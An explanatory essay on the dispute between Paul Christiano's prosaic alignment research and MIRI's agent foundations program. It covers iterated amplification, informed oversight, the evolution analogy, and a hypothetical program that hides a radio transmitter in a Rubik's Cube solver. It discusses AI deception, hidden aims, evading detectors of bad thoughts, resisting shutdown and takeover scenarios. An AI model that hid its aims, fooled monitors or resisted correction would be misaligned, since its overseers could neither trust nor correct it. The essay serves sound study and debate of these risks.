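# The methodological disagreement between Paul Christiano's prosaic alignment research and MIRI's agent foundations research

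## The two research programs and their exchange over iterated amplification

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what their developers intend, and they worry most about future systems that are smarter than the people in charge of them. From about 2014, Paul Christiano and the leading researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, disagreed about how to do this research. Christiano, a computer scientist who spent part of this period at OpenAI, wanted training methods that would make ordinary deep learning systems safe without making them less capable. The MIRI researchers thought that people had to understand intelligence much better first, and that building a powerful system without that understanding would be very dangerous.

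### The systems in question

Most of the disagreement concerns systems trained by gradient descent. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train one, developers choose a loss, a formula that scores how bad the network's outputs are on some data. They compute whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, then move each parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. In symbols, θ becomes θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the parameters, L is the loss, ∇L is its slope with respect to each parameter, and η is the step size. In reinforcement learning, the score is a reward for the results of actions, such as points in a game. After enough steps the network may be very good at its task, but the developers chose only the data, the loss and the general layout of the network. They did not write the procedure the trained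 network carries out, and mostly they cannot work it out from the parameters.

In MIRI's first technical agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein call a smarter-than-human system aligned if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. Christiano uses the word more narrowly. In an August 2019 interview with AI Impacts, *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he described alignment failure as a case where people try to build an AI that does what they want, and the AI is not even trying to do it. He calls the extreme case, in which a system strategically deceives its developers and resists correction, egregious misalignment. A corrigible system accepts correction and helps its operators stay in control. The narrower definition matters when people compare probabilities. Christiano guessed in 2019 that alignment failures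 reduce the future's expected value by about 10%, though he said he had made the number up, and that figure excludes most of what other people count as AI risk.

Christiano uses "prosaic AGI" to mean artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the full range of human abilities, built by scaling known learning methods without any new idea about how intelligence works. He published his case for working on it in November 2016. He then put the chance of prosaic AGI at more than 10%, which he considered enough because he expected whatever AGI people built to share many techniques with the prosaic kind. He illustrated the danger with an autonomous company run by a reinforcement learner whose reward is profit. It could sell cheaper widgets than its human competitors, but it could also influence governments, extort rivals and manipulate people. While such companies were weak, the law could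 restrain them and their shareholders could keep the gains. Once they grew stronger than their owners and the police, nobody would know how to train them to serve the shareholders' actual interests, which, unlike profit, are not easy to calculate.

Christiano also wanted the safe version to be competitive, meaning nearly as capable and as cheap as the best unaligned system that others could build. The alignment tax is the extra cost, delay or lost capability that developers accept to make a system aligned, and he wanted it close to zero.

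Iterated amplification is his best-known attempt at this. MIRI (2016) announced an early form of it to its readers in March of that year as "algorithm learning by bootstrapped approval-maximization", or ALBA. The difficulty it addresses is that a person cannot judge the work of a system much smarter than they are, so the person needs help that improves along with the system. Developers start with a model that is weaker than a human and, they hope, aligned. A person takes a hard question, splits it into easier ones, gives those to copies of the model, and puts an answer together from what comes back. The person and the copies together do better than the model alone, which is the amplification. Developers then train a new model to give directly the answers that this slow and expensive team would have given, a step that Christiano calls distillation. The new model takes the old one's place in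 the team and the cycle starts again:

Mₙ₊₁ = Distill(Amplify(H, Mₙ))

where H is the human and Mₙ the model after n rounds. The safety argument has the form of an induction. If the first model is aligned, and if each round turns an aligned model into a stronger aligned model, then every later model is aligned too. The second "if" carries nearly all the weight, and most of what MIRI's researchers had to say against the scheme was about it.

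### The agent foundations agenda

MIRI's program, agent foundations, studies idealised models of reasoning and agency to remove confusion about what an advanced agent is. MIRI calls this kind of work deconfusion, which means making a vague concept precise enough to reason about. Soares and Fallenstein split alignment into three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues its goals, making it tolerant of its programmers' mistakes, and giving it beneficial goals. They spent most of their pages on reliability because it offered the largest number of questions that somebody could start on in 2014.

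One of those questions concerns logical uncertainty. Suppose a box has one chute going in and two coming out, with a very complicated machine inside that takes a ball and drops it into one of the two exits. Ordinary probability theory can describe a reasoner who does not know which machine is in the box, but not one who has the complete blueprint and still cannot tell where the ball will come out because working through the blueprint takes too long. The theory assumes that anyone who knows the machine also knows everything that follows from its design. Soares and Fallenstein point out that any agent reasoning about the effects of running a piece of software, or about the consequences of a plan, is in the position of the person with the blueprint.

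Decision theory studies which of an agent's available actions is best. This is hard to determine when the agent is a deterministic program. Such a program will take exactly one action, so comparing that action with the others requires specifying what would happen if the program did something it does not in fact do. No existing theory gave a satisfactory way to do this.

Ray Solomonoff's idealised learner of 1964 sits outside its world and receives one bit of data at a time. A real agent is part of the world it is learning about, and that world computes the agent. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to state what good learning means for such an agent, which is the problem of naturalised induction.

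They also asked how an agent can trust a successor smarter than itself. The agent cannot check each of the successor's actions beforehand, because if it could, the successor would not be smarter. In formal logic, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem also obstructs the argument that the successor's reasoning is sound because it is much like the agent's own, which is sound. By that theorem, a sufficiently powerful consistent system cannot prove its own consistency.

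Christiano had worked on these problems himself, so he knew the research he was disagreeing with. The 2014 agenda cites his work on assigning probabilities to logical sentences, including his proposal for the starting probabilities, but says that neither his proposal nor a rival one is fully satisfactory.

### Who "MIRI" was

In this dispute, "MIRI" usually means three people: Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, Soares, who was its executive director by 2017, and Fallenstein. Yudkowsky's position predates the 2014 agenda. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, he said that he had never had much hope of approaching an AGI project on the verge of destroying the world and giving it results that would make its AI safe. The project, he said, would need to have worked with that level of concern "from the ground up". Christiano wanted nearly the opposite,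 a way to direct whatever techniques the field had already developed towards human values.

Some of the institute's other staff saw it differently from those three, as its second agenda shows. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), by Jessica Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, surveyed eight problems that arise for systems like those machine learning already produces. Taylor, the lead author, was then a researcher at MIRI. In a talk that year, *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, she presented the agenda as a new project based on the premise that future AGI systems may well share many qualities with present-day machine learning.

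Five of the eight problems are about training a system to understand what people want of it. The system should notice when its training data leave a case undecided and ask, imitate humans doing difficult tasks, help an overseer judge its work accurately, pursue goals about the world instead of its own sensor readings, and form concepts that leave out unusual borderline cases. The other three are about limiting the damage when the goal is slightly wrong, by keeping side effects small, stopping once the job is reasonably well done, and removing the incentives to manipulate operators or compete for resources.

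Much of this agenda resembles Christiano's work, and Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that conversations with him inspired several of its topics. They also adopt something close to his demand for competitiveness, citing his warning that if alignment techniques do not keep up with intelligence, large gaps will open between what people can do safely with machine learning and what they can do efficiently. The paper, whose second author is Yudkowsky, is evidence that MIRI was thinking about machine learning. But Taylor and colleagues also describe Soares and Fallenstein's agenda as valuable, and they want guarantees that few machine learning researchers would have thought to ask for, such as that a system will make no significant mistakes after some period.

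Taylor then wrote the most careful early account of the disagreement. She put "MIRI" in quotation marks throughout to remind readers that she meant the shared view of Yudkowsky, Soares and Fallenstein, not the opinion of everyone at MIRI. She listed eighteen intuitions, of which four belong to both sides, six motivate agent foundations and eight motivate Christiano. She had checked with Soares that the agent foundations entries resembled some of his main reasons. She said she found all eighteen at least somewhat compelling and remained somewhat optimistic about Christiano's approach. MIRI's *February 2017 newsletter* (2017), sent on 16 February, refers to an earlier post on why MIRI's researchers and Christiano were pursuing different directions. That post is very probably Taylor's account, which would mean it appeared by the middle of that month.

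### The exchange of 2018

On 16 March 2018 Yudkowsky wrote *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, which set out his objections to ALBA and its successor. The text, which he described as "basically unedited", went online later that year with Christiano's replies inserted between its paragraphs. Yudkowsky began by saying that he could not state Christiano's position as Christiano would, and warned that he might be attacking a straw version of it.

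His main objection was that a large organisation of aligned parts need not be aligned as a whole, since the parts may not know what the whole is doing. He granted that exactly imitating a good person would avoid many of the usual dangers, but argued that a machine able to do this would already be a dangerous superintelligence, while an inexact imitation might contain harmful additions that no human could detect. The only method he had heard of for weeding out untrustworthy imitators was to train a million predictors and compare them, which he thought would take an impractical amount of computation.

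His warning about straw versions was fair. Christiano replied that the million predictors had been one of three techniques he offered when Yudkowsky asked how anyone could solve the problem, and that he had since become quite pessimistic about it. Yudkowsky had complained at the outset that each of Christiano's answers seemed to fix one difficulty while making another worse, and that he could see no single setting of all the variables that made the scheme work. That complaint still applies after this correction, since the proposal has so many open parts that it is as hard to be reassured by it as to refute it.

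Christiano offered AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, as a model of amplification. Its network guesses a move, a search through possible continuations finds a better one, and training teaches the network to guess the better move straight away, so the next search starts from a stronger network. Yudkowsky answered that the rules of Go settle who won, and that this exact score keeps every round of training aimed at winning. He argued that without an outside score, amplifying a network whose moves merely get somewhat better the longer it runs would lead to whatever opinion it happens to settle on, with no way to check whether its play had improved or worsened. Christiano agreed that amplification can do no better than letting the human think for as long as they like. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he believes that people, even with only a short time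 each, eventually converge on good enough answers.

In much of the document, Christiano grants the premise and disputes how much follows from it. In an overall comment, he called Yudkowsky's points legitimate difficulties for his proposal and said he largely agreed with Yudkowsky's description of them, though not with his description of what Christiano currently believed. He named two subproblems, using insight into a model's thinking to oversee it and making the model reliable in the worst case, and said that if Yudkowsky could convince him either was impossible, he would be largely convinced that he was doomed. But he thought these difficulties would affect any approach to alignment, and that working on decision theory or logical uncertainty in the meantime looked like "procrastinating on the key difficulties".

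Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky treated the exchange as a contest. Christiano twice proposed settling a point by finding simple tasks on which their expectations differed and trying them. Yudkowsky thought iterated amplification could not produce an aligned powerful AGI unless one already had an aligned superintelligence. But he also said that Christiano's thinking excited him, and he recommended that funders give Christiano as much money as he could use.

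Christiano described his way of working more fully in 2021. He alternates between thinking of a training method and looking for a failure story, a concrete and plausible account of how that method ends in a misaligned or uncompetitive system. Under his worst-case standard, he rejects a method if he finds one plausible failure story, however unlikely it is. If a whole class of methods fails for one clear reason, he calls that reason a fundamental obstruction and would count finding it as a lesser success. The procedure has since become known as builder–breaker, after the roles of proposer and attacker. By 2021 he also had a failure story for iterated amplification.

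### Common ground

The two sides could argue productively about details because they share the four intuitions Taylor describes. Both accept a weak form of orthogonality, which holds that a highly intelligent system can have a silly goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and that a mind found by blind search will probably have values far from human ones. Both also accept instrumental convergence, the claim that advanced agents with very different goals have the same reasons to gather resources and deceive their operators, because nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interference.

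The third shared intuition, called edge instantiation, is that for most objectives that look sensible at first, the highest-scoring outcome is a strange one that people would hate. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a system asked for a plan to cure Parkinson's disease. The plan might fill the world with robotic laboratories, which would do the research quickly but wreck the biosphere. The fourth is that such problems are hard to patch. Soares and Fallenstein observe that a developer who adds a penalty for deception gives the agent a reason to find behaviour that deceives people but falls outside the technical definition of deception.

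Christiano and MIRI agreed much more about what can go wrong than about how likely it is. In the 2019 interview, Christiano gave odds of perhaps two to one that there is a non-trivial alignment problem. He also stressed that there are many independent chances for things to turn out well, and said he estimated the risk to be lower than everyone at MIRI did.

Near the end of the full text on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky wrote that he could not point to any MIRI paper with a method that works to align an AGI, and that it would be odd to expect a workable scheme at this stage. Christiano agreed that nobody was claiming to have solved the problem, and he saw the main question as which directions were most promising.

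### The separate questions

AI Impacts ended its summary of the 2019 interview by noting that many of the disagreements between Christiano and MIRI were messy and still imprecise. The disagreements cover at least the following separate questions.

- Can anyone align a system that gradient descent has found, or should the way evolution produced humans, who do not share evolution's "goal" of reproduction, make people expect failure?
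- Does alignment need a theory of cognition first, or do researchers make more progress on the philosophical issues while they work on a concrete training scheme?
- Do Christiano's schemes make the core difficulty smaller, or do they only hide it, as MIRI's researchers suspected?
- Can many small pieces of thinking, none of which grasps the whole, add up to advanced thought without dangerous optimisation creeping in?
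- Will verification, the study of networks' internals and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour be enough to catch a model that has acquired the wrong aims?
- Must an aligned system be competitive across the board, or is it enough to have a limited one that can carry out a pivotal act, a single large action by which its developers stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI?
- Do technical problems usually turn out to be either solvable with moderate effort or impossible for a reason that somebody can state, as Christiano's experience with algorithms suggests to him?
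- Will people hold back from building dangerous systems once the evidence of danger is clearer than it was in the 2010s?
- Does success mean a guarantee that nobody ever creates an unaligned intelligence, or is it enough to leave the next generation of intelligences at least as well placed as humans were when they built them?

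## Whether systems found by gradient descent can be aligned: the arguments

Gradient descent finds parameters that score well on a loss. Developers can test how the resulting system behaves, but they can mostly only guess at its motives. Yudkowsky expects a powerful system made this way to have goals its developers did not intend, and thinks nobody knows how to prevent that. Christiano agrees this could easily happen, but thinks developers who work on the problem have a good chance of preventing it.

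### Human evolution and genetic fitness

Yudkowsky's main evidence is the human species. Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves, which biologists measure as inclusive genetic fitness. This measure counts the copies in an animal's relatives as well as those in its own descendants. If natural selection is like a training procedure, then fitness is its score, and the procedure produced a general intelligence that does not care about that score. Yudkowsky told the podcaster Sam Harris that people have hundreds of little goals and that none is to maximise fitness.

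Natural selection can favour one motive over another only if the two lead to different numbers of descendants. For most of human history, a person who liked sweet food, sex and their own children left about as many descendants as a person who wanted descendants and reasoned out how to get them, so selection did not favour wanting descendants. The difference began to matter only when people invented contraception, and by then humans had already evolved to like sex.

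In "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" (2022), a long list of reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone, Yudkowsky adds that human behaviour diverged from fitness late and in one short burst. This happened when people acquired contraception and much other technology, reflected more on themselves, and came more under the influence of culture. The adoption of farming, which he places about 40,000 years into humanity's 50,000-year rise, had not caused the divergence. Someone inspecting the species every thousand years would therefore have found its behaviour still in line with fitness for nearly the whole period.

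He also gives a reason why competence should survive such a change when the goal does not. Training corrects a system's false beliefs because they produce wrong predictions, but a system with the wrong goal may behave exactly as the developers want in every case they test, which leaves training no error to correct. Yudkowsky therefore expects that in situations unlike its training, the system will stay competent but use its competence for something other than what the developers want.

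All of this rests on a single example. Yudkowsky gives it great weight because it is the only known case of an optimisation process producing a general intelligence. It proves that selecting for an outcome need not produce a mind that wants that outcome, but not how often this happens or whether a selector trying to avoid it would fail. One speaker in the dialogue *The Standard Analogy* objects that experience contradicts the lesson, since people constantly train deep learning systems for very specific tasks and get systems that do them. But the humans in Yudkowsky's story also did what they were selected to do, reproducing very successfully for as long as their circumstances stayed the same.

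Some critics of the evolution analogy argue that fitness measures how strongly selection acts, and that calling it evolution's objective is imprecise. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* makes this case. A commenter on the essay accepted most of its facts but still thought natural selection a reasonable analogy for a trained system that ends up with the wrong goals. The commenter seems right, because the argument needs only a process that selects for one thing and produces creatures that want other things, whether or not biologists call the first thing an objective.

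### The Rubik's Cube program

Yudkowsky's 2018 document has a second argument, which doesn't depend on evolution. Suppose developers want a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. They can run any candidate on a large number of scrambled cubes and give it a score such as

score = (share of cubes solved) − c × (average number of moves)

where c is a small number that sets how much they care about short solutions. Now take two programs. Program A solves every cube, in 25 moves on average. Program B makes exactly the same moves, and while it runs it also switches the computer's memory on and off in a pattern that turns the machine into a radio transmitter and sends signals to the mobile phone network. The two programs have the same score. Gradient descent follows differences in the score, and here there is no difference to follow, so training gives no push away from B and towards A.

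Yudkowsky calls this the "X-and-only-X" problem. The developers can easily check that the program does X, here solving the cube. But they want a program that was optimised to do X and nothing else, and they cannot tell from its moves on the cube whether it was. They could test for phone signals once they had thought of them, but they would need such a test for every harmful extra behaviour, including those that no human would recognise.

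A transmitter is very unlikely to end up in a cube solver by accident. The danger arises when the system writing the program has aims of its own, such as getting a message out of the building. Christiano preferred to describe this in two stages: reinforcement learning optimises the agent only for X, but this is liable to produce an agent that is itself optimising for Y, and the agent's actions then serve both. On this description, the cube problem is closely related to the evolution argument, because an agent might acquire its own aims in the way evolution illustrates, and its developers might then fail to detect those aims from its work, as in the cube example.

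Yudkowsky said in 2018 that a careless team can plug in the score for X and start training, while a careful team has new basic problems to solve first. He thought that difficulties of this general class would very plausibly add two years to a project, but he did not say the problem was unsolvable. He had granted that exact imitation of a person would avoid many of the usual dangers, and it would avoid this one too. Whether an inexact imitation avoids it depends on the kind of error. An imitation that differs from Christiano only in having five fewer IQ points is unlikely to hide a transmitter in a cube solver. But one that is only good enough to fool a human judge gives no protection against any Y that the judge can't detect.

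Christiano agreed, and said he was not counting on exact imitation. In his own solution, the score depends on the agent's thinking as well as its output. An overseer smarter than the agent examines both, for instance with the help of a second model that shares the agent's parameters and is meant to explain what the agent is doing. He calls this informed oversight. If it works, the overseer sees the code for the transmitter, understands what it is for, and gives program B a lower score. The developers also search for situations in which the agent would behave badly, or try to prove that there are none, or try to understand its internals well enough to see why it would not.

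He called both parts hard but said he didn't yet see a reason to be "super pessimistic" about either. Yudkowsky's 2022 list gives such a reason. When developers train a system against a detector of bad thoughts, they get fewer bad thoughts but also ones that are harder to detect, and they can't tell from the score alone how much of each they have. Christiano's remedy therefore needs an overseer that sees nearly everything relevant, because whatever it misses is in the same position as the transmitter was under the original score.

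### Christiano's answers to the evolution analogy

In the comments under Yudkowsky's document, Christiano gave three reasons for not taking human evolution as a forecast. One is that nothing in natural selection corresponds to an attempt to make a goal hold up in unfamiliar circumstances. He compared evolution to a developer who uses existing machine learning and makes no effort to avoid catastrophic failures outside the training data. A developer who did make an effort would train on cases where the intended goal and other goals lead to different behaviour, and on cases where the system seems to be unobserved, and would use whatever they could learn about its thinking to construct harder cases. The evolutionary equivalent would be to hand out contraceptives in the Stone Age and breed only from the people who refused them.

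Quintin Pope makes a similar point with ice cream, another of Yudkowsky's examples, in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. Our ancestors had no ice cream, so evolution could not select against a taste for it, whereas developers can penalise unwanted behaviour as soon as they see it. This is a good answer for every situation that developers can construct, but Yudkowsky replies that they can't construct the most important one, where a system is strong enough to choose whether to overpower its makers. He expects training on toy versions of that choice to produce fixes that fail when the choice is real.

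Christiano's next reason is that the overseer can be at least nearly as intelligent as the system in training. In his experience, Yudkowsky and Soares tend to answer the robustness point by imagining a very wide gap in intelligence between the two. He finds that unreasonable, because before developers have an extremely intelligent AI, they will have, or could choose to train, a slightly less intelligent one to help supervise it. The overseer would be smarter than the system in training if amplification works, and only a little less smart if it doesn't. Natural selection, by contrast, had no intelligence and could not inspect what its products were thinking.

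How much this helps depends on how gradually AI improves. In an interview with Daniel Filan (2021), Christiano guessed that roughly one to five years would pass between AI systems that double human productivity and AI systems that make human labour obsolete. He thought Yudkowsky would see a good chance that it would take only a month. Developers could train and check many generations of overseers in several years, but they might manage very few in a month.

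The last reason is that developers can choose an easier target. Breeding a species to care about some precise and complicated thing would be hard, but Christiano thought alignment was much more like breeding an animal for docility. A corrigible system does not need to have the right view of everything people value. He saw a reasonable chance that humans could breed a race of docile superhumans with the basic methods they already have.

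### Claims that nothing can work

Christiano had already argued in 2016 against being confident that prosaic AGI can't be aligned. Somebody who says that a problem is solvable claims that at least one method works. Somebody who says that it is unsolvable makes a claim about every method there could be:

- Solvable: ∃m such that m works
- Unsolvable: ∀m, m does not work

The claim that the problem is unsolvable covers every possible method, including those nobody has thought of, so a critic cannot establish it by refuting ten proposals. Christiano compared it to the claim that nobody can break into a certain computer system, which security researchers find very hard to establish for the same reason. He concluded that it would be unwise to assign a high probability to infeasibility. If the problem was infeasible, people who worked on it could expect to learn why. This would be valuable because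 developers would then know that they could not catch up on alignment after building AGI and would have to coordinate to avoid a catastrophe. He also thought that AI researchers would probably not seriously move to another kind of AI without very strong evidence that the problem was infeasible.

This argument is convincing against a claim of strict impossibility, but Yudkowsky does not make that claim. In "AGI Ruin" he says that if a textbook arrived from a hundred years in the future, with all the simple ideas that turn out to work, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He claims that humanity is not on course to find those ideas in time. That is still a claim about many methods, but only those that people will discover and get working before somebody builds a dangerous system, and the record of the research so far is some evidence about it.

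Christiano replies that the record is too short to support much confidence. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), his answer to "AGI Ruin", he says that society has put very little total effort into alignment, and that MIRI would probably fail at most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve. He therefore takes MIRI's failure to find a formula for corrigibility as only weak evidence that corrigibility is unworkable. He also argues that Yudkowsky lets a future AI choose among all possible ways of causing trouble, but objects to particular versions of future researchers' ideas as if they would never find better ones. This asymmetry is partly justified, since the AI in these scenarios is much smarter than the researchers, but Christiano thinks Yudkowsky treats a difference of degree as a difference of kind.

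### The "strange failure mode" dispute

In a 2021 account of his research method, Christiano called egregious misalignment an "extreme and somewhat strange failure mode" and felt that it should be possible to avoid it however the empirical facts turn out. Yudkowsky found the phrase bizarre. He wrote that they both agreed such misalignment happens by default when someone optimises hard for almost anything, paperclips included. He worried that a newcomer would read the sentence and conclude that a large model trained to please human raters is safe unless someone adds unusual extra code to it. He said that avoiding the failure would require technology that does not exist, and that nobody could yet describe this technology concretely enough for an ordinary machine learning engineer to write a skeleton of the program.

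Another commenter offered a comparison with bridges. Most physically possible bridge designs would collapse as soon as they were built, but real bridges reliably stay up because engineers do not pick designs at random. The comparison makes a valid point against the common argument that the next mind built will be dangerous because most possible minds would be. Yudkowsky answered that the comparison relies on someone being able to sketch a bridge that stands up, and that in alignment nobody can. His answer removes the reason for optimism, but it does not make counting possible minds a sound way to estimate the danger. The odds depend on what the builders know, which he thinks is very little.

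Christiano compared misaligned AI to badly insecure software, which is also in some sense the default and, under certain conditions, will also turn its owner's computer against them. His intuition was that if he writes code that ends up searching for ingenious ways to kill him, he must have made an avoidable mistake in designing it. The comparison shows that a failure can be both normal and avoidable, so he and Yudkowsky were not contradicting each other as directly as it seemed, but it doesn't show that anyone now knows how to avoid this failure. One commenter found the word "preventable" empty, since sitting on a live grenade is also preventable. Christiano replied that the statement is far from trivial unless prevention just means not running the AI.

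He did not have the same intuition about bridges. He wrote that if someone asked him whether engineers should be able to design a bridge that stays up even in the worst case, his gut reaction would be to ask why that should be possible. The commenter who had brought up the grenade suggested that the cases differ because a heavy enough load brings down any bridge, whereas there may be at least some way to build an AI well. Christiano had said only that the failure seems preventable, and that this intuition does not seem to depend on empirical facts. The intuition helps to explain why he was willing to hold his methods to a worst-case standard. But he did not think the danger was small. He told Filan in the same year that the expected loss from alignment failures was perhaps 10% or 20%, having put it at about 10% in 2019, and that the loss would be close to total if people failed at alignment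 as badly as possible.

### The lists of 2022

Christiano's answer to "AGI Ruin" contains 19 agreements and 27 disagreements, most of which he stated without argument. Among the agreements, he concedes several points in the case against ordinary training. He thinks developers probably could not physically implement and train on any reward function that people would want an arbitrarily smart AI to maximise as hard as it could. He accepts that training an AI on a reward does not generally make it want the reward. He also thinks that beyond some level of capability, a very wide range of motives would produce good behaviour in training, because an AI that wants almost anything has a reason to score well and so preserve its influence.

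Christiano even doubts that a model could absorb kindness from examples. He thinks a model trained on records of what a kind person would do is more likely to learn to predict the process that produced the records than to acquire a general habit of kindness. So he accepts that selecting for behaviour does not determine a system's motives, which is the main thing Yudkowsky wanted to establish with the example of human evolution.

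Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about what happens to alignment as systems grow more capable. Yudkowsky expects alignment learned at a low level of intelligence to fail when an AI moves to a high level, because conditions change drastically. Christiano answers that no foreseeable way of building AI requires such a leap, since developers can keep training the system as its intelligence gradually increases. He calls Yudkowsky's reasoning about how trained systems behave in new conditions roughly right on many points, but too sloppy to support a conclusion several steps away. He thinks most of these questions are subtle, and that people could learn a lot about them in advance but mostly don't yet know the answers.

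The evolution analogy comes up here too, because humans became capable rather suddenly. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Pope argues that the suddenness had causes specific to evolution. Natural selection built human brains, which then gained abilities by learning much faster than selection could have added them. Pope denies that AI training will contain a second, much faster process that escapes gradient descent as human learning escaped natural selection. If he is right, the late, sudden jump in human abilities gives no reason to expect a similar jump in AI.

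By 2022 Christiano had expanded his remark about docility into a thought experiment about actively breeding humans for friendliness and corrigibility. He thinks it quite likely that the humans would stay friendly and corrigible across the whole range of present human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans ran the breeding carefully and never stopped, he thinks it would plausibly break down only at a level very far beyond present human abilities. Nobody can run this experiment, and one commenter who agreed with nearly all of Christiano's list said he was quite uncertain what to expect from it.

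Yudkowsky argues in his list that docility is harder to instil than it looks. An agent that is switched off will fail to reach nearly any goal, so an agent that reasons well about its goal will find reasons to resist. He compares training for corrigibility to taking a system that has learned the general rules of arithmetic and teaching it that 222 + 222 = 555 as a special case. Developers might get that answer on the training problems, but he expects it to break on new problems far outside them. The comparison assumes that resistance to correction follows from good reasoning as strictly as 444 follows from the sum. This is true for an agent that cares only about a distant outcome, but Christiano disputes, among other things, that gradual training has to produce such an agent.

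### The 2025 book and its critics

Yudkowsky and Soares put the argument to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For", covers why an AI trained to be helpful would end up wanting the wrong things and how gradient descent differs from natural selection, according to the online companion, *Resources for Chapter 4*. The main evidence is still human evolution.

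*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, an essay written in response to the book, applies the comparison with breeding to dogs. Breeders choose their animals' environments and which behaviour leads to offspring, much as developers choose the training text and the rewards. Over about ten thousand years alongside people, dogs have developed a strong hormonal response to human faces and lower stress hormone levels than wolves, and many modern breeds hardly ever attack anyone unprovoked.

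The essay then argues that gradient descent should do better than breeding because it adjusts every parameter on every example, while a breeder has to wait for a useful mutation. A language model can also give a good account of what people want from a companion when asked, whereas a dog's genes contain no such concept. The essay concedes that understanding what people want is different from wanting it, and that a superintelligent dog might be a disaster, since it could replace humanity with better owners.

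A MIRI staff member, who said that he was not a technical researcher and that the view was his own, answered the breeding objection with the example of tigers. Tigers are bright orange because their prey can't tell orange from green. Selection acted on how tigers look to deer, but not on how they look to anyone with better colour vision. In his view, developers likewise shape only those properties of an AI that they know how to test. Dog breeders also start with an animal whose basic character is already fixed, and even so, the pugs they bred have trouble breathing.

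The critic he was answering agreed that the danger is serious but disagreed with this explanation of it. The critic argued that counting the many strange systems that would pass the developers' tests is no use, because training strongly favours simple functions and most of the strange ones are not simple. For the critic, the question was whether the simplest function that fits the developers' data is the one they had in mind. The staff member replied that the only sane starting assumption is that nobody knows how to choose the right data. By then, both thought that developers do not know which data would produce the motives they want, but they differed over how unpredictable the result is. The book suggests that an AI's preferences might be so chaotic that two attempts at training would turn out differently, while the critic cited experiments in which separately trained networks turned out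 much alike.

In a talk in December 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic and said he was speaking only for himself, laid out the book's argument as three premises and a conclusion:

- AIs built with anything like current techniques will have a complex tangle of alien drives that happened to produce well-rewarded behaviour in training.
- What such AIs want most is a world that is basically worthless by human standards.
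- A superintelligent AI will be able to get what it wants most, because it will be in a position to take over the world.
- So if people build superintelligence with such techniques, it will take over and create a world that is basically worthless.

Carlsmith thinks it plausible that the drives will be alien, though he has doubts. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not make them want it. But a model trained on human writing has concepts such as goodness, and training can attach motives to them. He also complains that some people counted the odd behaviour of Sydney, an early chatbot in Microsoft's Bing, as evidence that alignment is hard, without counting the many well-behaved assistants as evidence that it is easier.

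Carlsmith mainly objects to the inference that an AI with alien drives would create a worthless world. He traces it to an older idea, the fragility of value, which holds that if an AI optimises hard enough for values that are even slightly wrong, it will sacrifice everything those values leave out. This idea is a reason to worry about an AI that rules the universe, which Yudkowsky calls a sovereign. Carlsmith says developers are trying to build assistants that follow instructions safely, and that such an assistant may have quite strange values without being dangerous. He would be interested in an argument that corrigibility is fragile, meaning that an AI with slightly wrong motives would stop accepting correction, but he does not think anyone has produced one.

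Carlsmith compares such AIs to image classifiers. With the right alterations to a photograph, a classifier will call a gorilla a school bus, a mistake no person would make. Its way of seeing is alien, but that only means it goes wrong on some inputs. To cause a catastrophe, an AI would have to go wrong on the inputs that matter, and do so by seizing power. Carlsmith thinks the book doesn't justify expecting either.

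This is the best criticism of the book's argument as Carlsmith reconstructs it, but it is weaker against Yudkowsky's 2022 argument in "AGI Ruin", which does not require perfect values. Yudkowsky says he would accept an AGI that performs some pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also separates the plan of building a sovereign from the plan of building a corrigible AI, and thinks the corrigible one slightly less hopeless. His arithmetic comparison attempts the argument Carlsmith wants, but it is only an analogy. Carlsmith says he is unimpressed by the wider claim that corrigibility goes against the nature of rational agents. But he agrees that there is a real tension to resolve, because an AI that pursues some long-term outcome tenaciously and creatively has a reason to go rogue, and developers have to stop it acting on that reason.

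### The premises behind the conclusions

Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on the premise that at some point an AI passes from conditions where people can correct it to conditions where they can't, and that so much changes on the way that the earlier corrections no longer hold. Human evolution fits this premise well, because natural selection couldn't prepare humans for contraception in advance or adapt them to it in time. But if AI improves in small steps and somebody competent examines each one, human evolution is a much weaker guide to what to expect.

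But for Christiano's conclusion to hold, each small step also needs a trustworthy overseer that sees enough of the next system's thinking to notice a wrong motive. He grants that many different motives produce good behaviour in training, so he can't rely on that behaviour to tell them apart. If an overseer misses a hidden aim in one system, it may then use that system to supervise the next, and the outcome could be bad even if progress is as gradual as Christiano expects.

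## What experiments on trained models show about the disagreement

Christiano's overseer is a team of weak helpers who each do a small part of the thinking. The team can keep up with the system being trained only if people and models can split hard thinking in this way. Yudkowsky doubted that they could, and in 2018 Christiano proposed testing this by experiment.

### The test proposed in 2018

Yudkowsky expressed his doubt by asking how a long series of short-lived helpers could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that uses the curvature of the loss without computing the full matrix of second derivatives. Each helper would run for at most one day, start out knowing only arithmetic, and be bright enough to understand algebra by the evening. He picked this example because he knew of no everyday metaphor that explains the method well enough for an engineer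 to use it. A helper who never learns calculus could contribute only by following rules it does not understand. Its good intentions would be useless, because it could not tell whether the whole system was using the method for good or evil.

Christiano replied that one obvious way to convince Yudkowsky was to "actually run the experiment", though not on this exact task, because inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of the time. He first wanted to know which tasks Yudkowsky expected to be impossible.

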